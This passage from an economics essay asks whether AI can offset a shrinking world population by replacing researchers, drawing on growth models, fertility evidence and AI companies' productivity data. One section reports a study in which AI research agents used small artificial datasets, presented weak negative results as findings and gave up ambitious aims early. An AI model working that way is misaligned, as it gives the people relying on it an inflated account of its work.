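Smith's point about customers works in the same way. A Korean firm facing a shortage of young workers can automate and sell abroad, so the shrinking home market hardly matters. When every market is shrinking, it has no growing market to turn to. The patent results have a similar limit, since Acemoglu and colleagues measure the share of patents in labour-saving fields. Inventors who switch into those fields change the direction of research without adding to the total.

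Automation could still help at the world level, because a worldwide shortage of young workers would give inventors everywhere a reason to develop machines that replace them. In a rough calculation where everyone lives to 85, a constant population has 1.18 births a year per 100 people, and one that shrinks steadily by 1 percent a year has 0.75. Applying the country estimate to this difference gives an income gain of about 10 percent. After a century of decline at that rate, slower discovery would leave income about 10 percent lower than with a constant population, so the two effects would roughly cancel.

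They would not cancel for long. Acemoglu and colleagues' estimate describes the level that income reaches, and once the age structure of a steadily shrinking population has settled, young workers stop becoming scarcer relative to old ones. But the loss from slower discovery keeps growing, to about 20 percent after two centuries and 37 percent after five. To keep raising income, firms would need new labour-saving ideas, and the supply of new ideas is itself in dispute.

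### How large the effect is for the world

*Is Less Really More?* (Budolfson, Geruso and colleagues, 2025) is mainly about climate change. It compares a future in which the world's population shrinks, which the researchers consider most likely, with one in which it keeps growing for another two centuries. In 2200 the two populations differ by billions of people, but the temperatures differ by less than a tenth of a degree Celsius.

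Emissions per person should fall a long way before a change in fertility has much effect on population size, even under pessimistic assumptions about policy, so each additional person would add little warming.

The slow arrival of extra people does not cancel their effect on knowledge in the same way, because ideas accumulate. An idea found in 2150 is still useful to everyone in 2200. Budolfson and colleagues estimate that a smaller population slows the innovation behind long-run productivity and living standards by a "quantitatively important" amount. In a revised version of *Is Less Really More?*, they use a more modest comparison, in which the population settles above today's level.

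Suppose the population peaks in 2085 with income growing by 1 percent a year. The table gives rough estimates, from Jones's equations, of how much lower income per person would be in 2200 than if the population had stayed at its peak.

| Rate of population decline | β = 3 | β = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% a year (about IIASA's central scenario) | 5% | 20% |
| 1% a year | 12% | 37% |

Compared with a population that kept growing by 0.5 percent a year, the losses with β at 3 would be 13 and 19 percent. If ideas are as hard to find as Bloom and colleagues think, the loss by 2200 is modest. More optimistic assumptions about research productivity imply a larger loss, because each missing researcher would have contributed more. People in 2200 would still be richer than people are now in all these cases.

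These figures, like any estimate for 2200, come from a model. Nobody has observed the world's population shrinking in modern times, and there is no other world to compare it with.

### What evidence would settle it

When the last ice age ended, rising seas cut some groups of people off from the rest, creating the closest thing we have to several separate worlds. Kremer, whose work on Tasmania and Flinders Island Jones cites, compared these regions around 1500, before European ships reconnected them. The joined landmass of Europe, Asia and Africa had the most people and the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, in order of size. The pattern supports a link between population and ideas, but it comes from only five cases and from a time before anyone did research for a living. It doesn't settle whether a world of four billion people with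 universities would discover things much more slowly than one of ten billion.

Individual research fields offer many more cases. An economist could find fields that lost researchers worldwide and measure how quickly improvement slowed. But people leave fields that have run out of promise, so a slowdown may have caused the departures. The most useful cases are therefore fields that researchers left for unrelated reasons, such as the collapse of Soviet science funding in the 1990s. If fields that lost half their researchers kept improving at nearly the same rate, that would be strong evidence against Jones's model. If they slowed roughly in proportion, the pessimists' central assumption would have passed a much harder test than any so far.

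Better measurement would also narrow the range for β. Bloom et al. and Fort et al. reach different conclusions largely because one team measures the results of research by growth and the other by patents. Tracking physical results in many fields, such as crop yields, battery capacity or years of life saved, would avoid the problems with both measures, although researchers would still have to convert each result into its effect on income.

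Direct evidence for the world as a whole will come late. Research effort has been growing about three times as fast as population and could keep growing for some time after the population peaks, so a measurable fall is unlikely before the second half of this century. By then machines may be doing much of the research, in which case population will no longer be a guide to how much effort goes into finding ideas.

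## Can AI take the place of missing researchers?

In Jones's equations, research effort equals the number of people. AI could add a second kind of researcher. Whether that would keep growth going depends on where the machines come from and whether research can be done without people. The calculations below, most of which are not Jones's, extend his model by adding AI to the idea production function under different assumptions.

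### AI that keeps growing by itself

Let C be the amount of AI working on research. A simple way to combine it with the population N is

research effort = C^m × N^(1−m)

The weight m lies between 0 and 1. If C rises by 1 percent while N stays constant, research effort rises by m percent.

Suppose C grows at a rate g_C for reasons outside the model, while the population shrinks at η. Research effort then grows at m × g_C − (1 − m) × η. As before, steady growth requires effort^λ and A^β to grow at the same speed, so

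growth rate of A = (λ/β) × (m × g_C − (1 − m) × η)

Knowledge keeps growing if the last bracket is positive, that is, if m is greater than η ÷ (g_C + η). If the population falls by 1 percent a year and the AI input grows by 20 percent, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8 percent. A small m is enough because the AI input doubles about every four years, while the population takes seventy years to halve.

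If m is 10 percent, β is 3 and λ is 1, knowledge grows by 0.37 percent a year. That is slightly more than Jones gets from a population growing by 1 percent a year without AI. The table shows long-run growth of income per person for other values, again with the population shrinking by 1 percent a year.

| Weight of AI in research (m) | AI grows 5% a year | AI grows 20% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | fades to zero | fades to zero |
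| 5% | fades to zero | 0.02% |
| 10% | fades to zero | 0.37% |
| 20% | 0.07% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 0.67% | 3.2% |
| 100% | 1.7% | 6.7% |

AI slows the decline in growth even where it doesn't prevent it. With m at 2 percent and AI growing by 20 percent a year, research effort falls by 0.58 percent a year instead of 1 percent, and income levels off at 1.8 times its starting level instead of 1.6 times.

A laboratory can estimate its own m from its budget. If an organisation spends its money well, each input's share of spending equals its weight. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies this textbook result to AI companies. A research group that costs $200,000 a year per scientist would reach the 4.8 percent threshold by spending just under $10,000 of that on AI.

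That is a low bar, but sustaining 20 percent growth forever is much harder, even though AI now grows far faster than that. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango 2026) cites estimates by Korinek and McKelvey that American spending on AI computing grew by more than 140 percent a year in 2024 and 2025, and quality-adjusted AI output by more than 2,000 percent a year. American private investment in AI reached about $286 billion in 2025. If that investment grew by 140 percent a year, it would exceed world output in about seven years. After that, C could grow only as fast as computing got cheaper. Chips kept improving quickly for four decades only because ever more researchers worked on them, and a shrinking population can't supply such an increase.

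But even a short burst of growth would matter a good deal. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses the same idea production function to calculate the effect of AI research effort growing very fast for ten years after it catches up with human effort. In that calculation, TFP rises about fiftyfold over the decade, which would otherwise take more than 300 years. With γ at a third, that requires research effort to grow at least 125,000-fold, or more than triple every year.

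### AI that the economy has to pay for

If computers don't get cheaper by themselves, people have to buy more of them out of what the economy produces. Let machines have weight k in making goods:

Y = A^σ × K^k × N^(1−k)

K is the stock of machines. If investors put a constant share of output into machines, including the computers that do research, then K and C both grow as fast as output in the long run. Writing g_Y for the growth of total output and g_A for the growth of knowledge gives two relations:

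g_Y = σ × g_A + k × g_Y − (1 − k) × η

σ × g_A = γ × (m × g_Y − (1 − m) × η)

Putting the second into the first gives

(1 − k − mγ) × g_Y = −η × (1 − k + γ × (1 − m))

The right-hand side is negative as long as people contribute to either goods or research, so output must shrink if k + mγ is below 1. The flow of new ideas then falls toward zero and income per person levels off, as it would without AI.

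If investors add 1 percent to the stock of machines, output rises by k percent directly and eventually by another mγ percent through new ideas. If k + mγ is less than 1, the extra output doesn't pay for the next 1 percent of machines, and growth dwindles. The table shows how large k has to be for growth to continue.

| Weight of AI in research (m) | k needed if γ = 1/3 | k needed if γ = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
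| 10% | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| 50% | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 100% | 0.67 | 0.33 |

Today k is about a third, roughly the share of income that goes to owners of capital. With γ at a third, AI that took over all research and nothing else would not prevent stagnation in this model. If ideas get harder to find half as fast as Jones assumes, γ doubles and that AI would just reach the threshold. The disagreement over β therefore matters more here than it does for population alone.

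Passing the threshold isn't enough if people still do some of the work. With m at 1 and k at 0.75, output must already be growing by roughly 3 percent a year for the feedback to outweigh the shrinking workforce. Population stops affecting the result only if machines do everything (k and m are both 1).

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, find the same threshold in different notation. They assume that AI can replace workers throughout the economy and that output pays for research. Using Bloom and colleagues' estimate of 0.32 for γ, they find that growth keeps accelerating if the weight of machines in production is above 0.68. They also argue that growth could exceed 30 percent a year without new ideas, because people could build digital workers so quickly. This would require that an AI able to do one worker's job cost about $15,000 and that the economy save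 a fifth of its output. They give about even odds to widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century.

Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas*, are more doubtful. In one of their models, AI helps researchers rule out dead ends. Innovation still collapses if the number of researchers falls, even if AI improves steadily, because AI only multiplies what people do. In another model, general knowledge and AI speed each other up. If the number of researchers falls in both fields, growth survives only if the product of λ/β for general research and λ/β for AI research exceeds 1. If the first is one third, the second must be above 3. They conclude that a growth explosion needs an unlikely combination of values and is "not imminent".

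Almeida and colleagues also restate one of Jones's formulas, in which knowledge grows at n ÷ (β − the share of research tasks that machines do), where n is population growth. In their example β is 0.66, so growth explodes as machines approach two-thirds of the tasks. With β at 3, no share is large enough to cause this. With a shrinking population n is negative, so the formula gives no lasting growth. In January 2024, when they wrote, they set aside AI that matches people at everything as science fiction. Their pessimism is about AI as an assistant, so we can infer little from it about AI that works alone.

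### Research that still needs people

So far we have assumed that more computers can always make up for fewer people at some rate. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, suggest instead that growth is limited by whatever is essential and hard to improve. In the GovAI webinar, Ben Jones illustrated this with sugar beets. Once machines harvested them, beets became so cheap that they shrank as a share of the economy, while services that are hard to automate grew as a share. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

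Suppose research needs all its tasks in fixed proportions, from running experiments to deciding what to try next, and machines do a share s of them in no time at all. People then have only the remaining tasks to do, and research effort is

N ÷ (1 − s)

Faster machines can't raise this further. Effort jumps once, when the machines take over their share, and then falls with the population. The next table uses Jones's equations with λ = 1, β = 3, initial growth of 1 percent and a population shrinking by 1 percent a year.

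| Share of research tasks machines do | Research effort is multiplied by | Years until population decline cancels the gain | Ceiling on income per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | – | 1.6 |
| 50% | 2 | 70 | 1.9 |
| 90% | 10 | 230 | 3.1 |
| 99% | 100 | 460 | 6.7 |
| 100% | no limit | never | none |

Stagnation returns in every row but the last, though continued automation can delay it for a very long time. Research effort holds steady if the share of tasks left to people falls as fast as the population. If that share falls by 3 percent a year, effort grows by 2 percent and income by about 0.67 percent. Ben Jones described a simulation in which an economy grows steadily this way for five centuries and never quite automates everything.

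Historical evidence supports the idea that spreading machines to new tasks matters more than improving them. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Jones and Tonetti calculate that American private business would have lost 87 percent of its TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 if it had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but its machines had kept improving.

They then project the model forwards, and Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance (2026) summarises their scenarios. If machines eventually do everything, income becomes infinite in about two centuries. If people keep some tasks permanently, growth slows in the long run. In the baseline, the tasks left to people dwindle but never quite disappear. Even in the most favourable scenario, growth takes decades to explode. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of computers that invert matrices very quickly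 while people still decide which matrix to invert. He thinks growth will speed up only once machines have taken over the vast majority of these weak links.

Critics mostly dispute the dates. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that this approach leaves output only 4 percent higher by 2040. In the fastest scenario, growth reaches 13 percent by 2040, but Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, expects at least 30 percent by then because he thinks automation will come sooner.

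Aghion and his co-authors also describe a way AI could make matters worse. If some steps in research need people, AI might help rivals take over an inventor's market more quickly, which would make human research less worth paying for. They show in an appendix that this could slow growth or even end it.

These models largely agree at the extremes. If machines do all the work in both goods and research, growth no longer depends on how many people there are. If automation stops while some research tasks still need people, and other tasks can't replace them, growth fades as the population falls. Research budgets could help to show which extreme is closer to reality. As AI gets cheaper, its share of spending should hold up or rise if it replaces people easily, and fall if people are the bottleneck.

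### What the AI companies measure

The clearest figures come from AI companies' studies of their own staff. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says its employees wrote everything by hand until 2023, then used chatbots for short pieces of code, and later turned to agents, AI systems that can carry out longer tasks on their own and write entire files. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Anthropic's model Claude now writes 80 percent of the company's code, up from less than 5 percent before the company released a preview of its coding agent, and code output per person had risen eightfold by 2026. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, since agents can write a lot of code that nobody would otherwise have bothered to write.

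Cunningham and colleagues collect some closer measures. In a survey, Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, made them about four times as productive, though this is very likely an overestimate. Anthropic also compared Claude's research decisions with those of its own researchers. Mythos Preview's decisions were better 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for the 2025 models. This figure is more interesting than the survey result because choosing what to do next is supposed to be the human part of the job, but Anthropic was testing its own product.

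OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing that went to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Willison (2026), a software developer, reproduces an OpenAI chart showing that the median researcher's daily spending on such agents rose from close to nothing in February to about $150 in June and about $600 in late August.

These amounts allow a rough guess at m. At $600 a day, AI's weight is above the 4.8 percent threshold unless a researcher's pay and experiments together cost more than $12,000 a day. That is possible at a company that runs experiments on very large chip clusters, so the weight could be on either side of the threshold. Spending has also risen as the agents have improved, as one would expect if AI were replacing human work rather than running into a human bottleneck. But six months is a short time, and a new tool's share of spending nearly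 always rises at first.

### Agents and open-ended questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether agents can do research without help. They gave an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agent couldn't look up the answers. For each question, it had six days, $3,000 worth of access to the model and further computing for experiments. The papers' original authors then reviewed its work as they would a conference submission.

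The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed much the same directions as the authors, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and then presented the weak negative results as findings. In both cases the agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. Automated reviewers criticised the work in every one of dozens of rounds, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the design.

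Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed in nearly all the same ways. The sample was only two papers, and the reviewers knew they were reading AI-written work. Stronger models have come out since, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and the team plans to repeat the experiment with newer ones. Still, the result resembles the scenario in which people remain the bottleneck, because the agents were fast at most of the tasks but poor at the few that decided whether the work was any good.

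Agents have done better where a computer can score the result, but their gains are small on problems that people have already worked on extensively. METR, which has reviewed OpenAI's systems, tested AI models on a contest to train a small language model, NanoGPT, as fast as possible. Contributors had already made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* reports that a further 1 percent improvement took people about 16 hours, or $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026, and they contributed little.

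Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent in this position to a robot that helps pick apples by taking the low-hanging ones. On this view, a burst of discoveries soon after agents arrive is weak evidence of how many more will follow.

### Whether progress in AI can feed on itself

Unlike other research, AI research can improve the AI that does it. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI may find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop could keep speeding up AI progress without more researchers or computing power. They multiply the strengths of three links in the loop, and the product has to exceed 1 for progress to keep speeding up.

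- How much algorithms improve for a given increase in research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, which makes this about 1.
- How much capability rises when algorithms improve. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score, doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points.
- How much research effort rises with each extra point of capability. Nobody has measured this directly.

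Given the first two values, the third must be at least 15 percent a point. At that rate, 4.5 points double research effort, which is just enough to double efficiency again in the same time. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure from the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. Claude improved by 16 points over the period, so each point was worth about 9 percent. Reaching the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold gain.

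The estimate is rough. The fourfold figure is probably too high, which would make the true return even lower. But an average over 16 points would not show any recent improvement, and Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising. Two of them wrote in a note for METR (2026) that they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

Other inputs could also slow the loop. Better algorithms may help only if computing power also grows, and in 2024 about 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing went to experiments and other work besides final training runs. If AI improves only some of the algorithms that a model needs, the rest soon limit progress, and the acceleration is brief.

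Replacing missing researchers is a much easier test for AI than sustaining the loop, which has to drive progress with every outside input held constant. To offset a population that shrinks by 1 percent a year, AI needs only a small weight in research, as long as computing power keeps growing. AI that falls short of 15 percent a point could easily do that for the next few decades. Over centuries of decline, the two tests become more alike, because a smaller economy has to pay for the computers. Cunningham and colleagues include this in a fuller version of their model, in which revenue from AI pays for more computing and data, but they have not yet estimated that version.

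### Research outside AI

The population argument is about knowledge in the whole economy, but AI companies employ a small fraction of the world's researchers. Their work is also unusually well suited to automation. A program can test a faster algorithm within hours, while a drug trial takes years and needs patients. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate the narrow abilities that improve AI from the broad ones that raise economic output. Progress in the narrow abilities could speed up without a speedup in the broad ones, and mathematics and software would then advance much faster than messier fields.

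*Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) reviews the evidence on AI in science generally. In a study of papers published from 1980 to 2025, Hao and colleagues found that scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who don't. The range of topics studied has narrowed by 4.6 percent. Productive scientists may be quicker to adopt AI, so the threefold gap probably overstates its effect, and more papers do not necessarily mean more useful ideas. If researchers with the same tools crowd into the same questions, they duplicate each other's work, which in Jones's equations means a lower λ.

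Other evidence, however, suggests that AI is more an assistant to researchers than a replacement for them. After AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, became available, basic research on proteins with previously unknown structures increased relative to research on those with known structures. In drug discovery, AI has helped most with moderately novel drugs and at companies whose experts can recognise its false leads.

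Bazzichi and colleagues also model how companies choose between safe, small improvements and risky combinations of distant ideas. In the model, automating some research tasks initially leads companies to take more risks. Under some conditions, further automation makes them cautious again, because rivals with the same AI will soon overtake any breakthrough.

AI's effect on output is still hard to see. In a 2026 survey of over 5,000 executives, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported that AI had not changed their company's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years.

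### What a delay gives up, and whether the deadline matters

The cost of a delay depends on how well AI replaces researchers. Suppose AI grows by 20 percent a year and more capable models raise its weight in research from 5 to 20 percent. Long-run growth would then rise from almost nothing to 1.1 percent a year, and a ten-year delay would leave people about 10 percent poorer at any later date. If AI can do nearly everything, the loss is far larger. Once growth reaches 13 percent a year, as in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, each year of delay lowers income at a given date by more than 11 percent. That is slightly more than the income lost to a century of population decline in Jones's model without AI.

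If machines can never do more than half the tasks in research, AI raises the ceiling on income from 1.6 to 1.9, so delaying AI postpones a modest gain.

A short delay can put AI out of reach only if building it takes nearly all the research that a shrinking population can still do. Agents can already do all the engineering for a research paper, so it is hard to believe that so much work remains. But they still lack the judgment to choose a good approach and abandon a bad one, and nobody knows how much research it will take to give them that judgment. Hanson's argument also depends on the resulting AI being good enough to replace researchers completely. Improvements in agents make that more likely, but they also reduce the chance that so much work remains.

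Existing models would stay in use during a delay in developing more capable AI. A biology laboratory that spent 5 percent of its budget on them would offset its share of a 1 percent yearly decline in people, provided that the amount of AI this money bought grew by 20 percent a year and that the AI could substitute for scientists. If only complete automation can replace scientists, existing models won't be enough, and growth would keep slowing until people ended the delay and built AI that could replace them.

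## Would the stagnation last, and could AI still be built later?

A delay followed by stagnation would do permanent damage only if the population kept shrinking and people lost the ability to build AI. If they kept that ability, they could end the stagnation by building AI later, and if the population recovered, they would have as much time as they needed. Demographers have studied whether the population will keep shrinking, and most expect birth rates to stay low. Far fewer people have studied whether technical ability would be lost, so the evidence on that comes from a few unusual cases and some arithmetic.

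### How often low birth rates have recovered

Annual fertility rates change when women have children earlier or later. A woman who has her second child at 34 instead of 27 still has two children, but she lowers the annual rate in one year and raises it seven years later. Completed fertility, the average number of children that women born in a given year end up having, avoids this problem.

Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, conclude that completed fertility has not rebounded where it has fallen low. Sex, Drugs and Economics' *Can fertility return to replacement levels?* (2026) quotes the count behind this. Completed fertility has dropped below 1.9 in 24 countries in the Human Fertility Database, an international collection of birth records, and has not since returned to 2.1 in any of them.

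The cut-off of 1.9 leaves out the United States, where women born in 1958 had 1.99 children on average and those born in 1978 had 2.20. Fertility has therefore recovered at least once from slightly below replacement, although today's annual rate of about 1.57 suggests that younger Americans won't match the women born in 1978. Completed fertility fell over twenty years in 17 of 18 other countries with similar records, and rose only in Denmark, from 1.88 to 1.91.

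Annual fertility rates have sometimes recovered after falling below replacement. Mongolia's rate fell from 7.3 children per woman in 1974 to fewer than 2 by 2005, then climbed steeply, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *A New Normal*. Kazakhstan's rose from about 1.8 in 1999 to more than 3 some twenty years later. Both countries were recovering from the collapse of the Soviet economic bloc, when many couples had put off having children, and neither had been below replacement for long.

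The baby boom after the Second World War is the best evidence that a rich country can recover from low fertility. In England and Wales, the annual fertility rate fell to about 1.7 children per woman in 1933 and reached 2.9 in 1964. Robin Hanson, who expects innovation to stop as the world's population shrinks, said on The Jim Rutt Show (*Robin Hanson on Declining Fertility Rates*) that such reversals haven't lasted, and that the American boom was over within a decade or two. But nobody planned the boom and few people expected it, so demographers could also fail to predict another one.

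Geruso and Spears have the stronger argument for the next few decades, but their evidence is weak for predictions over centuries. The women they count were born by about 1980, so most countries have had low completed fertility for only a generation or two. The 24 countries also share much of their culture and economic history, so they provide far fewer than 24 independent tests.

### What governments have achieved

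Romania banned abortion in 1966 and made modern contraception almost impossible to get. The annual fertility rate nearly doubled within a year and then fell back, but completed fertility, the number of children women have over their lives, did not change. Geruso and Spears find more widely that policies to encourage births can change annual fertility rates a good deal while completed fertility stays about the same.

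Governments have had more success lowering fertility than raising it. China's "Later, Longer, Fewer" campaign of the 1970s, which preceded the one-child policy, lowered fertility by almost one birth per woman, according to a study that *Sex, Drugs and Economics* describes. The campaign relied on severe penalties, and fertility was already falling.

Rahman, Sakamoto and colleagues (2025), in *Reversing fertility decline in Japan with foreign pro-natalist policies, 1990–2035*, are more hopeful about policy. They reviewed 61 studies and found that cash benefits, including paid leave and payments at birth, had the most influence on births. Japan spends 0.74 percent of GDP on such benefits, and they put its chance of reversing its fertility decline by 2035 at 29 percent. If by 2030 Japan matched the 1.5 to 1.7 percent spent by Australia, Hungary or France, the chance of a reversal by then would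 be about 70 percent or more. But a reversal means only that the rate starts to rise. Even France, which had the highest fertility among the countries they compared, was below replacement at 1.80 in 2022. They also cite an earlier review that found the effect of higher cash transfers was usually temporary.

*Global fertility in 204 countries and territories, 1950-2021, with forecasts to 2100*, from the Global Burden of Disease project, forecasts world fertility of 1.65 in 2050 and 1.62 (range 1.35 to 1.95) in 2100 if countries adopt policies to encourage births and also meet United Nations targets for education and contraception. Better education and contraception tend to lower fertility where it is still high, so the scenario doesn't isolate the effect of policies to encourage births.

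Even if policy doesn't restore replacement fertility, it can matter a good deal by changing how fast the population shrinks. The next table assumes a replacement rate of 2.1, generations of 30 years and λ = 1. Its last column gives the total research effort that a population shrinking for ever would still supply, measured in years of effort at the starting rate.

| Births per woman | Yearly decline | Research effort still to come |
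|---|---|---|
| 1.26 (Japan, 2022) | 1.7% | 59 years' worth |
| 1.62 (world forecast for 2100, with policies) | 0.9% | 116 years' worth |
| 1.80 (France, 2022) | 0.5% | 195 years' worth |
| 2.00 | 0.2% | 615 years' worth |

If the world had France's fertility instead of Japan's, people would do more than three times as much research in the future. A modest rise in births would therefore greatly help a government worried about a deadline for AI. Jones's warning that a planner can act too late is less pressing, because with his parameters the threshold comes two centuries or more after the peak.

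### Whether norms could change

Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick, who think humanity is already below replacement, blame low fertility partly on a mismatch between women's position outside the home and men's inside it. If they are right, births should rise as men do more at home. In their conclusion, which Sawyer (2026) reposted in *New Paper*, they expect fertility to stay near 1 child per woman in East Asia because of unbalanced gender norms and "toxic education systems". They think it might stay near 1.5 in more egalitarian northern Europe. On those guesses, greater equality would add at most about half a child per woman, and northern Europe would still need another 0.6 to reach replacement.

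They expect only a small rebound worldwide, as women who postponed births have them later. They write that AI or shifts in who makes up the population could change this. Their observation that children come in whole numbers makes a large change in either direction easier to imagine. The average can fall quickly when some women stop one child sooner. A drop from 1.8 to 1.3 means that half of all women have one child fewer. To get from 1.3 back to 2.1, four women in five would have to have one more, which would take a much broader change in how people live.

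### Families that pass on high fertility

Jones raises the possibility that high-fertility groups will end the population decline. He links it to a 2002 suggestion by the economists Oded Galor and Omer Moav that evolution could play a key role in economic growth. Researchers who have modelled the inheritance of fertility disagree about whether renewed population growth is inevitable.

Jason Collins and Lionel Page assumed in 2019 that each generation's fertility depends only on that of the generation before. Under this assumption, high-fertility families become a growing share of the population, and average fertility in rich countries always rises. It has instead fallen over the past half-century.

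*The cultural evolution of fertility decline* describes a less rigid model that Martin Kolk and colleagues used in 2014. At the start, 80 percent of people prefer small families. If children reliably inherit their parents' preferences, people who prefer large families eventually dominate. Low fertility lasts only if new ways of life that favour small families keep appearing. That condition may not be hard to meet, because modern societies constantly produce new ways of life. Hanson said on The Jim Rutt Show that fertility fell as radio spread in India and as television spread in Brazil, with programmes that showed small families as the ideal.

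Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, show that the population can shrink for ever even without new ways of life. They divide women into a high-fertility type, who have F daughters each, with F above 1, and a low-fertility type, who have fewer than one. A daughter of the high type stays that type with probability p and otherwise switches. If nobody switches back, the number of high-type women changes each generation by a factor of

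p × F

If p × F is below 1, the high type shrinks and so does the whole population, even though people of the high type have more than enough children to replace themselves.

In their numerical example, some daughters also switch to the high type. High-type women have 1.2 daughters, 80 percent of whom stay high type, while low-type women have 0.33, 75 percent of whom stay low type. The population shrinks, as Arenberg and colleagues say, but their figures imply a fall of only 1.3 percent per generation. At that pace, the population would take more than 1,500 years to halve, and the research effort still to come would equal more than 2,000 years at the current rate. The example disproves the claim that inheritance guarantees growth, but in a world like this, population decline would not create a deadline for AI that anyone need worry about.

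Under this formula, a group whose women have 2.5 children on average has to keep 84 percent of those children, but one whose women have seven, like Israel's ultra-Orthodox in recent decades, needs to keep only 30 percent. So the outcome depends on whether groups with very high fertility stay that way.

Arenberg and colleagues' data suggest that most do not. In surveys from 48 mainly poorer countries, which account for 60 percent of the world's births, the number of children women had by age 30 fell in all but two countries. It also fell in each of 16 groups of Indian women, divided by region, religion, education and whether they lived in a town. Among American women, completed fertility fell by about 20 percent between those born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s, for religious and non-religious women alike.

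Fertility also passes only weakly from parents to children in the general population. *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* finds that each additional sibling is associated with having about 4 percent more children. At that rate, someone with five more siblings than average would have about a fifth more children, or 1.8 where the average is 1.5.

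Closed communities are different. The Amish, a Christian group in North America that avoids much modern technology, number about 400,000 and have been doubling roughly every twenty years. If they kept doing so while everyone else shrank by 1 percent a year from a peak of 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, the world's population would start growing again around 2240, at just under 3 billion. This is not a forecast, but it shows that one small group could end the decline within about two centuries.

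Groups whose high fertility depends on keeping modern life at a distance can raise the population more easily than they can raise the number of researchers, so their growth might not end the stagnation. Jones's model assumes that everyone finds ideas, but Amish children usually leave school at about 14. Descendants who stayed Amish would do little research, and those who left for university would probably have as few children as their new neighbours.

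### Longer lives

Gilson (2022) reports in *Baby Bust* that Jones counts longer life expectancy among the unknowns that will affect his result. If nobody died, the population in his model would grow even at today's low birth rates, because people of every age in it keep having children. In reality, women have nearly all their children before 50, so extra years at the end of life add no births.

Longer lives raise the number of people alive at any one time. If births fall by 1 percent a year and everyone lives to 100 instead of 85, the population at any date is 28 percent larger. It therefore falls to any given size about 25 years later, but it still shrinks at the same rate.

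The gain for research could be larger. If people did research from 25 to 80 instead of 25 to 65, the number of researchers and the research effort still to come would both grow by about half. This assumes that people in their seventies find ideas as readily as people in their forties.

If nobody died, the population would not shrink, but it would level off instead of growing. If each generation is three-quarters the size of the last, all the generations add up to four times the first. A constant population is enough to remove Jones's ceiling on income, so medicine that could do this would end the Empty Planet result even if birth rates never recovered. Developing it would take a great deal of research, which would have to be done while the population was still shrinking.

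### What a late recovery would be worth

*Long-term population projections* (Spears, Vyas and colleagues, 2023) added scenarios in which fertility recovers, which earlier long-run projections had left out. Even a very late recovery would change whether AI could ever be built.

Suppose that when the population peaks, AI still needs a hundred years of research at the peak rate. A population that falls by 1 percent a year forever supplies exactly that much effort in total, so it gets ever closer to AI without reaching it. If the population instead stops falling after a century, at 37 percent of its peak, AI arrives 200 years after the peak. Hanson also expects innovation to restart eventually, though perhaps only after many centuries.

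Fertility is therefore likely to stay low for the rest of this century, but what happens after that is uncertain. Permanent stagnation would require fertility to stay low in every large group, which is a much stronger claim than the evidence supports.

### How a smaller world could lose technical ability

In Jones's model, knowledge is never lost, so people can end a ban on AI at any time and resume where they stopped. In reality, techniques do disappear, but Jones quotes Kremer, who studied isolated islands that lost tools or died out, as judging such cases "of limited importance when looking at the world as a whole".

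That judgment seems sound for the next few centuries. Tasmania had a few thousand people, no writing and no contact with anyone else. A world that shrank by 1 percent a year from 10.3 billion people would still have its libraries and about 1.4 billion people after two hundred years, roughly as many as in the 1880s.

Written records don't preserve every technique, because some depend on people who know how to carry them out. In the 1980s, the United States made a secret material called Fogbank for its nuclear warheads. When it needed more in the 2000s, it had few records of the process, and nearly everyone who had made the material had retired or left, according to the US Government Accountability Office. Engineers spent years and tens of millions of dollars learning to make it again. Their eventual success supports the view that lost skills cause delay more often than permanent loss.

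A ban on AI might work in a similar way. Much of what people know about training models is in published papers and code, but some is experience held by staff at a few companies. If a ban lasted forty years, nearly all of them would have retired. After a ten-year pause, most would still be working, and some would have spent the pause running and studying existing models.

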